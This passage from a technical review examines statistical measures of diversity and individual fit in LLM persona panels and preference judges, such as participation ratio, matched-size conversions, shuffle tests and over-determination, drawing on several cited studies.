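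The participation ratio avoids this by using the eigenvalues of the matrix C. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the panel's total variation follows one pattern across the judges, and the J eigenvalues add up to J. The ratio is

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ² = J / [1 + (J − 1)·q̄],

where q̄ is the average of C_jk² over pairs of different judges. If every judge varies in its own way, the eigenvalues are all equal and PR is J. If one pattern accounts for everything, PR is 1. The formula has the same shape as Kish's, but squaring removes the signs, so opposite judges count as similar.

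That makes the two-camp panel worth exactly one judge, because reversing one camp's choices gives the other's. The default-following panel is worth 1.4. The two panels therefore look alike by this measure, even though the two-camp panel reproduces the human split exactly and the default-following panel is far from it. The eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue does distinguish them. All ten judges have the same sign in the default-following panel, but five are positive and five are negative in the two-camp panel. A researcher who reports the participation ratio should also check these signs.

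The number of items can change the result a great deal. With only 20 items, independent judges have some similarity by chance, and squaring makes these similarities positive, so they don't cancel out. The coin-flip panel's participation ratio is 10 with a very long list of items but only about 6.9 with 20.

The other is whether the researcher subtracts each judge's average before comparing judges. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes the participation ratio on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) after subtracting their mean. According to the paper, the result measures the shape of the spread and leaves out the direction that all the texts share. With preference labels, the same step would remove a shared lean toward the default. If label A always marks the model's favourite, the default-following panel's participation ratio rises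 from 1.4 to 10 on a long list of items, for the same reason that its kappa was 0. Li and colleagues avoid this by not subtracting the averages.

### Converting a panel into a number of people

A participation ratio of 4 is hard to interpret, since even real people don't reach the maximum on a short list of items. Li and colleagues convert it into an equivalent number of human raters. They draw m labels per item at random from the human label distribution, compute the participation ratio of these m simulated raters, and repeat this for many values of m. The spectrum-matched size is the m at which the simulated raters' ratio equals the panel's.

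Their other conversion uses the panel's squared error against the human distribution. Let p_ik be the share of the panel's labels on item i that went to option k, and let h_ik be the human share. The panel's error E is the average over items of Σ_k (p_ik − h_ik)². For m random human labels, the expected error is V/m, where V is the average over items of 1 − Σ_k h_ik². The error-matched size is the m that gives the same error as the panel:

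m = V / E.

When the public is evenly divided between two options, V is 0.5. The next table shows all four counts for the example panels, using the average values that 20 items would give.

| Panel | Kish's formula on residuals | Participation ratio | Spectrum-matched size | Error-matched size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Coin-flip | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
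| Fixed-choice | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Two-camp | Undefined | 1 | 1 | No finite value |

The spectrum-matched size corrects for the short list of items, because the simulated raters are subject to the same chance similarities as the judges. The error-matched size equals the result of Kish's formula here only because people split evenly. The error-matched size has no finite value for the two-camp panel, because no number of randomly chosen people would split exactly in half on every item. None of the four counts distinguishes the coin-flip panel from the fixed-choice panel, because all four use single calls.

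Li and colleagues applied these counts to 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three language tasks, in which every item had also been labelled by 100 people. A further test, with a slightly different panel, used comments that people had rated as toxic or not.

| Task | Kish's formula on errors | Error-matched size | Spectrum-matched size |
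|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| The same question, different sentences (SNLI) | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? (αNLI) | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Is this comment toxic? | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

On the three language tasks, 32 judges reproduce the human distribution about as well as two to four random people would (the panel's error-matched size), and are about as diverse as four to seven people. If further judges resembled the existing ones, doubling the panel to 64 would raise the error-matched size by no more than 0.12, and an infinite panel would reach between 2.4 and 4.0.

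The spectrum-matched size is nearly twice the error-matched size because the participation ratio doesn't account for whether judges' residuals cancel when averaged, as they do in the two-camp panel. It also rescales every judge, so one that is far from human opinion counts as much as one that is close. On the αNLI task, a higher participation ratio was only weakly correlated with a closer match to people (rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.42 within panels of the same size). When Li and colleagues adjusted for how far the individual judges were from people, the correlations rose to 0.94 or more. They also constructed a case with no opposing camps in which the participation ratio of four judges rises from 2 to 2.29 while their squared error gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.31.

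Estimating these counts accurately requires many human raters per item. Li and colleagues recalculated the spectrum-matched size using fewer of the 100 available labels. With five labels per item, the median size was 3.35, 4.36 and 4.32 on the three language tasks, compared with 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50 from the full set. If the estimated human share is too high on some item, every judge's residual is too low by the same amount, which makes the judges look more alike. A preference study with three or five raters per item will therefore make its panel look more uniform than it is.

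### One model with many personas

All of these panels combine different models, while a persona panel usually runs on one model. Kohli notes that persona prompts could change the error correlations but does not test this. Published results on single models mostly report related measures, not the number of distinct judges. In *What Would GPT Click*, the average entropy of the simulated users' choices was only 0.02, which is close to unanimity. If all the personas choose the same option on every item, their residuals are identical and the panel is worth one judge. Calculating the number of distinct judges requires the labels for each item, not just an accuracy figure such as the 10.2 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost under a lenient persona in *SLMJury*.

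The kappas between personas' errors in the story-similarity study by Upravitelev and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many distinct judges a panel is worth. When two judges have the same error rate, the kappa between their errors equals the correlation, so kappa can replace ρ̄ in Kish's formula.

| Model | Average kappa between personas' errors | Effective number out of 31 personas |
|---|---|---|
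| Qwen3-14B | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.22 | 4.1 |

These estimates assume that practitioners and lay characters agree with each other about as much as they agree among themselves. They are also slightly too high if error rates differ, because kappa is then smaller than the correlation. gpt-oss-20b has the highest count, but its personas were the least consistent across repeated runs, so much of its apparent variety is probably noise. With these correlations, adding more personas could raise the counts to at most 2.6, 1.8 and 4.5.

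A persona can also change many labels without adding a distinct judge. Li and colleagues tested something similar by reordering the answer options. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the judge's new answers were more closely tied to the rest of the panel's than if the same number of labels had changed independently. Wrong answers changed more often than correct ones, and on the two tasks with three labels, about nine in ten changes went to whichever of the other two labels more people had chosen. Replacing one member of a random ten-judge panel with its reordered version changed the panel's spectrum-matched size by less than 0.1 on average. Persona prompts may change the size more than reordering does, but a high flip rate is not evidence that they do.

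Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, do measure one model that answers as many different people, using a different definition of worth. They start with survey questions that real people have already answered. For each question, the model answers with randomly drawn profiles, and the first k answers give a confidence interval for the share of people who would say yes:

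ȳ_k ± z·s·√(C/k).

Here ȳ_k is the average of the k simulated answers, s is their standard deviation, z sets the confidence level, and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average, and if that average is wrong, the interval stops containing the human average. In an illustration with a human share of 40% and a simulated share of 60%, intervals from about 18 or more answers miss the human share.

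The method picks the largest k such that, at that k and every smaller one, the intervals miss the human average on few enough questions. For 95% confidence, the limit is 2.5% of questions rather than the usual 5%, because the human average is itself an estimate. Huang and colleagues prove that this k would recover the size of the group if a model behaved like a fixed group of real people, with each call returning the answer of one member at random. When they tested several models on opinion surveys and school test questions, k varied considerably between models and subjects.

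This number measures how close the model's average is to the human average, and it can be high even if the profiles have no effect on the answers. If people split evenly on every question, a model that flipped a coin for every profile would look like a very large group of people. The number is more useful for deciding how many simulated answers to collect than for measuring residual homogeneity.

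### The shape of a simulated population

Xiao and colleagues instead treated each persona as a point in space. They gave each of eight models the same 1,144 personas, described by 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation and personality. The models answered as each persona, rating 44 statements about its personality on a scale from 1 to 5, and these ratings are the point's 44 coordinates. For comparison, the researchers used the answers of 2,058 Americans. They measured three properties of the cloud of points.

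Coverage is the share of the human space that the personas reach. Around each real person, the researchers draw a ball that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour:

coverage = (number of balls containing at least one persona) / (number of balls).

Uniformity is about whether the personas spread out or form clumps. It uses the Hopkins statistic, which compares two kinds of distance. Let U be the sum of distances from random positions in the space to the nearest persona, and W the sum of distances from sampled personas to their nearest neighbour. Then

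H = U / (U + W).

If the personas are scattered at random, H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, most random positions are far from any persona while the personas are close to each other, so H approaches 1. If they are spaced in a regular grid, H falls toward 0.

Complexity is the number of directions in which the personas vary locally. The researchers estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples them. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances from a persona to its k nearest neighbours, the estimated dimension at that point is

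−1 / [average of log(r_ℓ / r_k) over ℓ = 1, …, k − 1].

The last column of the table is the effective number of answer options in use, the inverse Simpson index, averaged over the 44 statements.

| Who answered | Coverage | Dimension | Hopkins statistic | Options in use (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
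| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |

Most model populations clump more than human ones and vary in far fewer directions. Qwen3-4B reaches 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its dimension is half the human value. This is possible because a thin curve winding through the space can touch many neighbourhoods without filling it. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to play literary characters, answered "3" to 83.7% of the questions. The training cut its coverage of the human neighbourhoods from 47% to 16%.

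MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-playing model, shows why no diversity measure should be used without human data. Its personas reach only 6% of the human neighbourhoods, yet it would look like the best simulator on three other measures alone: it has the highest dimension, a Hopkins statistic that matches random scatter, and the widest use of the answer scale. Its scores resemble those of a panel answering almost at random, whose answers would also spread in many directions and use every option. The model's self-introductions support this reading. They had the highest dimension of any model's, but only 17% of the variation in their language came from differences between personas.

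Xiao and colleagues tested whether a larger panel would help by drawing samples of 50 to 1,100 personas from each model. Coverage and dimension rose slowly and stayed far below the human values, and the populations became more clumped as the models produced more personas of the same few kinds.

The human coverage of 1.00 is not a fair target, however, because it compares people with themselves. If the balls extend to the fifth-nearest neighbour, a fresh sample of 1,144 Americans would reach about 0.89 on average. The personas also come from six countries and combine attributes at random, while the reference group is entirely American. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide reference would be harder to cover, which is probably true. But even a perfect simulation of people from other countries might miss some American neighbourhoods, so part of the gap may come from the difference in populations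 rather than from the models.

The models also exaggerate their assigned traits, though by less than Xiao and colleagues' comparison implies. Among models whose personas kept the right order from low to high on each trait, the high and low groups differed by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this gap with ordinary differences between groups of people, which are usually below 0.5. That comparison is too harsh because the personas were assigned to be high or low on the trait itself. If we sorted real people into thirds by a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about four standard deviations.

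The results also change with the task. In a second test, personas read a description of a dispute and rated on a five-step scale who was in the wrong. This is closer to a preference judgement than the personality test is. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, used an average of 1.2 of the five options and gave one answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 disputes. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on personality, used an average of 4.27 options. There were no human answers for the disputes, so we can't tell whether CoSER-Llama-8B's wider spread is closer to real opinion. The personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. None of the eight models is a general-purpose commercial model such as GPT or Claude, and most have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

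These measures need some adaptation for a preference panel. With two-way labels, many judges fall on exactly the same point. The two-camp panel occupies only two points, so the distance between judges in the same camp is zero, which makes the Hopkins statistic 1 and leaves the dimension undefined. Using each judge's share of A choices over several calls spreads the points out but adds noise. Coverage needs people who have each judged every item, but most preference datasets give each person a different handful.

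## Whether the simulated differences match differences between real people

Judges can differ from one another in stable and varied ways without matching the people they simulate. For example, a panel of ten judges might show as many distinct tastes as ten people would, but the judge built from Tom's profile might have Maria's taste. Checking for this requires building each judge from one real person, having the judge and that person label the same items, and testing whether the judge departs from the average on the items where the person does.

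### Deviations from the item average

Let X_ij equal 1 if person j picked reply A of item i and 0 if they picked B, and let judge j be the judge built from that person's profile. On item i, ĥ_i is the share of the matched people who picked A, and p_i is the share of the judges who did. The deviations from these averages are

d_ij = X_ij − ĥ_i for the person, and g_ij = Y_ij − p_i for the judge.

The item-centred correlation is

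r = Σ d_ij·g_ij / √(Σ d_ij² · Σ g_ij²),

where each sum covers every matched pair of labels. Its square is the item-centred individual fit, the share of the variance between people that the judges' labels can account for.

Subtracting the averages means judges get no credit for predicting what most people like. If every judge picks the majority's favourite on an item, the judges' deviations are zero, so their agreement with people on that item does not raise r.

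Computing r for the example panels requires an assumption about how preferences vary within the public. Suppose that half of the evenly divided public is liberal and half conservative, and that on every item one group prefers A by 60 to 40 while the other prefers B by the same margin. In the two-camp panel, one camp gets the liberal profiles and the other the conservative ones, and each camp always picks its group's favourite. Each judge then matches its person on 60% of items, so r is 0.2 and the fit is 0.04. No judge given only a person's politics can do better. Swapping the profiles changes r to −0.2 but leaves the fit at 0.04, so a study should report r with its sign.

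### The shuffle test

The shuffle test pairs each judge's whole set of labels with a randomly chosen person instead of the person in its profile, recomputes r, and repeats this many times. Like the swap of liberal and conservative profiles, the shuffle changes r but not the panel's entropy, the agreement between its judges, or any distance from the human label distribution. In the two-camp panel, r falls from 0.2 to an average of about 0. If the original r is no higher than the shuffled values, there is no evidence that the profiles give the judges any information about these people, however varied the panel is.

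Shuffling the pairs only within groups shows whether the fit comes from group membership alone. In the two-camp panel, judges with the same politics are identical, so pairing a liberal judge with a different liberal person leaves r at 0.2, and the whole fit comes from politics. A drop in r would mean that the judges also captured something particular to each person.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* applies the test to GPT-4.1's answers as the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' megastudy. The fit was 4.44% (r = 0.21), while the fit after shuffling never exceeded 0.036% across 10,000 shuffles within each study. The twins therefore contain a little information about the specific people they represent.

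Their version of the fit subtracts the human average from both sides, so getting an item's average wrong also lowers a judge's fit. Subtracting the twins' own averages from the twins' side instead raises the fit to 5.70%. The two versions differ only in the variance of the twins' deviations, so misplaced item averages must make up about 22% of that variance in the stricter version.

### How much of a person's answer is predictable

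Even an ideal judge would not reach a fit of 1, because people do not always give the same label twice. If the raters in an evenly divided population mislabel 10% of items, a judge that predicted every real preference correctly would have an r of 0.8 and a fit of 0.64. If the same raters labelled the items twice, the correlation between their two sets of labels would also be 0.64. A retest therefore estimates the highest fit that any judge could reach.

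This calculation is possible for Twin-2K-500, one of the datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, because 2,058 Americans answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The retest correlation was 0.612, so about 61% of the variance in people's deviations was stable and the rest was noise. GPT-4.1-mini answered as each participant, and its fit was 5.28%, about 9% of the 61% ceiling.

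The researchers compared the models' accuracy with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer. They scored both on the same scale within each dataset, but the scales differ between datasets.

| Answers simulated | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Item-centred fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
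| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Political attitudes, 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate in every comparison, but it has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question. A simulator is most useful when nobody has answered yet, so it can still be worth using even if it loses to the baseline. The result does show that accuracy above 70 is possible without any information about the individual. On Twin-2K-500, people reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The twins reached 89% of that figure and the baseline reached 92.6%, so the twins' score does not show that they closely imitate each person.

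The retest also makes it possible to split the stable variance. Of the 61.2 percentage points, a person's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4, and their reactions to particular questions for 54.8. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the particular reactions, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answers. This is a bad sign for preference judges, because the names of the two replies are arbitrary. A general lean toward "A" therefore means nothing, and nearly all of a judge's individuality has to lie in its reactions to particular items.

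The model recovered more when the profile was relevant. On ten questions about support for policies, the particular reactions it recovered accounted for 13.4 of the 55.7 points of stable variance. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they accounted for 0.4 of 49.7 points.

Longer profiles improved the fit, but not by much. In the megastudy, it rose from 0.10% with an empty profile to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with all of a person's earlier answers. A conventional regression reached 9.00% on the same records and 15.35% on Twin-2K-500. Unlike the language models, the regression could learn from other people's answers, but its result shows that the records contain at least two to three times as much information as the models used.

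Fine-tuning on human answers made the spread of the twins' answers more realistic but worsened their fit to individuals. In the megastudy, the standard deviation of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human value, so the fine-tuned model looks better if only the variance ratio is checked. But the variance that the twins recovered from people's particular reactions fell from 4.31 points to 1.71, and the average error of their item averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

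Kolluri and colleagues trained the model in the table's last row. The training brought its answers closer to the human distributions on new studies, but its fit on those studies was 1.83%, almost the same as the 1.77% of an untuned GPT-4o-mini.

### When the profile explains too much

The traits in a profile can also influence a judge's answers more than they influence the answers of the people described. *Answering the persona, not the person* measured this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed 31 of one person's survey answers, covering country, life circumstances and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 further questions as that person, one per call, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion.

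For every question, a regression predicted the answers from the profile, and the researchers scored it on respondents that it had not been trained on. They did this once for the real answers and once for each model's answers. To put the results on one scale, they multiplied the share of variance explained by the ratio of the simulated variance to the human variance:

explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers).

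| Average over 15 questions | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.279 | 0.259 |

The models' answers varied less than people's overall, but the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variance. The researchers call this over-determination. It did not occur for interest in politics, where nearly all of the personas said they were "quite interested" and the profile explained less than it did for people. It was strongest on whether children should learn obedience, where the profile alone produced 1.2 times the total human variance in both models.

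The models relied most on the line of the profile closest in meaning to the question. For GPT-5-mini, the value placed on following rules accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in answers about obedience. On support for reducing income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67%, compared with 14% among real people, for whom country mattered most. A preference judge may likewise rely most on a stated liking for concise answers when the two replies differ in length. The design may have strengthened the effect, because the values always came last in the profile, just before the question.

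The invented public shows how over-determination affects the metrics. Politics explains only 4% of the variance in people's labels, since knowing a person's politics changes the probability that they choose A from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4. In the two-camp panel, politics explains all of the variance. The next table adds a group-sampling panel, in which each judge picks its group's favourite with probability 0.6 on each call. Its figures are for very large panels.

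| Panel | Distance from the public | Between-persona variance | r with matched people | Gap between the groups, as a multiple of the human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-camp, correct profiles | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Two-camp, swapped profiles | 0 | 0.25 | −0.2 | −5 |
| Group-sampling | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |

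The group-sampling panel reproduces the liberal and conservative shares exactly, but its between-persona variance is close to zero and its r is one fifth of the two-camp panel's. Neither between-persona variance nor r detects exaggeration. Because r ignores scale, a judge that leans too far in the right direction can score as high as one that leans the right amount. Only the last column shows that the two-camp panel turns a mild difference of opinion into complete opposition.

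The right amount of between-persona variance therefore depends on what a judge represents, and more is not always better. If each call stands for a new person with the same profile, the profile should explain about as much variance as it does among people, which was 19% in the European data. If each judge stands for one individual whom the researcher could ask again, about 61% of the variance should be stable, based on the American retest. GPT-5-mini's average intraclass correlation over three calls was 82.5%, which is too high on either reading, though the 61% comes from different people and questions.

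Repeated calls do not supply the missing variation. Among real people, the profile left a variance of 0.808 unexplained, while GPT-5-mini's call-to-call noise was 0.098, or 12% of that. Each call answered a single question with no memory of the others, so even a higher temperature could not produce a simulated person who is consistently more trusting than their profile suggests.

The number of dimensions in the first table is a participation ratio computed across the 15 questions instead of across judges. It implies a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Random error in people's answers weakens these correlations and raises the number of dimensions for people. If 70% of the variance in each human answer were stable, removing this error would lower the number from 9.67 to about 7. Removing the random error in GPT-5-mini's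 answers would lower its number to about 4, so most of the gap between it and people would remain.

The two models' answers correlated with those of their matched people at 0.28 and 0.26. Two real people with the same profile would correlate at only about 0.19, because the profile explains 19% of the variance and nothing else connects their answers. Each model therefore predicted its person slightly better than another real person with the same profile would, but worse than the regression, which reached 0.436.

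The researchers also report that, after they corrected each model's average on each question, its answers were closer than real people's to the expected answer for the profile. The average squared distance was 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.808 for people. Low noise is enough to produce this result. A model that gave every persona the average human answer would have a distance of only about 0.2, despite showing no persona differences. The correlation with the expected answer is better evidence, because a model can't raise it by giving every persona the same answer. It was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for people.

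Removing the most influential attributes from the profile did not make the answers more human. When the researchers withheld the three attributes that mattered most for each question, the explained variance fell by about half, and the share of answers going to the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. When they withheld only the strongest attribute, the next one in the ranking became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions.

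### Groups that differ too much or too little

Matched personas can also be too alike. The average similarities in *The Persona Fidelity Gap* translate to angles of only 8 to 20 degrees between the tastes of personas in a group, compared with 47 to 56 degrees for matched real users. These angles are in a space of tastes that the researchers learned from about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. Building personas from a real user's history brought the overall distribution about 30 times closer to that of real users than free-form prompting did, on one measure of distance, but the personas still reached only 4.6 to 9.4% of the neighbourhoods that real users occupy.

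Some of the compression may come from the measurement, because the researchers placed the personas in the space by scoring their written answers for similarity to reference statements, while the users' positions came from their reviews. The personas' high accuracy on single items may come from following the average, as the item-mean baseline does, which ranks products well if most people like the same ones.

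Simulated and real group differences can be compared without matching each persona to a real person. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla et al., 2026) examined pairs of groups defined by up to four attributes. For each pair, it measured how differently the groups' real members answered and how differently personas with the same attributes answered, then correlated the two distances over many pairs. If personas preserved the pattern of human disagreement, the correlation would be strongly positive.

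| Task | Range of correlations across models |
|---|---|
| How appealing a website looks | −0.37 to 0.10 |
| Social and political opinions | −0.26 to 0.30 |
| Moral dilemmas | −0.30 to 0.09 |

The website ratings are the closest of the three to a preference between replies, and GPT-4o had the lowest correlation there. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected pairs on which people disagreed strongly, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. If the correlation over all pairs were 0.6, it would be about 0.3 among the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement. Groups defined by four attributes can also be small, which adds noise. Both effects pull a correlation toward zero, so they could explain the weak positive values but not the clearly negative ones.

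Other evidence points to simulations exaggerating demographic differences. Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, gave 124 Americans a two-hour questionnaire and built personas from parts of their answers. Among these participants, demographic similarity explained about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people answered. When GPT-4o simulated them from demographics alone, it explained twice as much. Adding personality traits, life stories and social habits brought the figure within about 6% of the human level. With traits and life stories but no demographics, it was 56% below the human level. Venkit and colleagues count this reduction as an advantage, but a faithful panel would show the same demographic influence as real people.

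Their main score combines what is particular to a person with what most people share. They argue that a persona should reproduce the pattern of a person's answers rather than each exact answer, so for each person they correlate the real and simulated answers across 72 questions. Some questions get high answers from nearly everyone, which raises this correlation for any sensible model. GPT-4o scored 0.45 with no persona and 0.67 with the full profile. Subtracting each question's average before correlating would show how much of that gain is specific to the person.

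### Predicting one annotator's preferences

Most of this evidence concerns survey answers, but *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of actual preference judgments. It used conversations from a public dataset in which people compare replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Thirty-two trained annotators chose reply A, reply B or "neutral" on 100 items per task, and four language models then predicted each annotator's choices on 60 of those items. The prompt contained one to eight of the annotator's own choices on other items instead of a description of the person. Some versions added the annotator's spoken explanation of those choices or a log of their clicks.

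A judge with no examples matched the annotators on 45.2% of harmlessness items and 49.6% of helpfulness items, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The personalised judges averaged 48.0% and 51.0% over all 64 combinations of model, example type and number of examples. The recommended combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% and 55.8%, which was 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points better than the same model without examples. Those gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues chose the combination using the same items they scored it on. Click logs often made predictions worse.

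Their control, which resembles the shuffle test, takes the examples from a different annotator and keeps everything else the same. The judge's accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with the right person's examples, and both differences were statistically significant. The examples therefore contained some information about the individual that helped the judge beyond the general benefit of seeing solved cases.

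Another of their checks is less convincing. On about a fifth of the items, the annotator disagreed with the consensus of the three people who had judged that item. The judges matched the annotator's label on 36.7% of these items for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. As He and colleagues point out, a judge that repeated the consensus would score zero, but one that picked one of the three labels at random would score 33.3%, so the judges could have achieved most of this accuracy without knowing anything about the person.

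The judges also did not reliably beat a predictor that always gives the annotator's most common label. They scored 1.9 points lower than it on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. Some people choose "neutral" far more often than others, and among the ten annotators who did both tasks this habit carried over from one task to the other (r = 0.73). Item-centring does not remove such habits. To test whether a judge predicts what someone likes, and not just how often they choose "neutral", a researcher should subtract each person's average as well as each item's. Because He and colleagues did not ask annotators to repeat their judgments, nobody knows how close 58% is to the best possible score.

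### When the distribution is enough

Matching individuals can be too strict a test, since a company that wants to know what share of the public prefers a style of reply doesn't need to predict any one person's choice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* recommends checking averages for claims about a population mean, distributions for claims about variety, and individual fit only for claims about specific people. It found that, of 52 studies that applied simulated answers, 35 had checked only averages and six had compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

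The group-sampling panel supports the objection. It is an ideal simulation of liberals and conservatives, yet its r with matched people is 0.04. If each judge represents a random member of a group, a low r is the correct result, and a high one would mean that the judges vary too little within each group.

The shuffle test also helps to decide whether individual fit matters. Shuffling the profiles would not affect training if a researcher discards them and pools the labels to train one assistant for everyone. But a dataset meant to teach a model to adapt to its user depends on the link between profile and label, which shuffling would destroy.

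But a panel's distribution may be correct only for the mix of people on which the researcher checked it. For example, if 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives prefer A on an item, and the two groups are the same size, the public and the two-camp panel both split 50/50. If the researcher then reweights the panel to represent a town that is 70% liberal, the panel predicts that 70% of the town prefers A, when 54% does. With swapped profiles, it predicts 30%.

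A test between the two extremes compares groups. It checks whether the answers of judges with a given profile divide as the answers of people with that profile do. The gap between the simulated groups should be as large as the gap between the human groups, giving a ratio of 1 in the last column of the panel table. An average ratio can hide errors in both directions. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a similar ratio, the slope of the simulated answers against the expected human ones, which averaged 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's slope was 2.0 on whether most people can be trusted and 0.28 on interest in politics.

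This group test needs no retest or matched individuals, but it needs many people per group. Preference datasets rarely have enough raters on one item to divide them by politics or age. A researcher can instead pool items by a shared feature, for example by measuring how much more often liberals than conservatives choose the longer reply and comparing that difference between the people and the judges.
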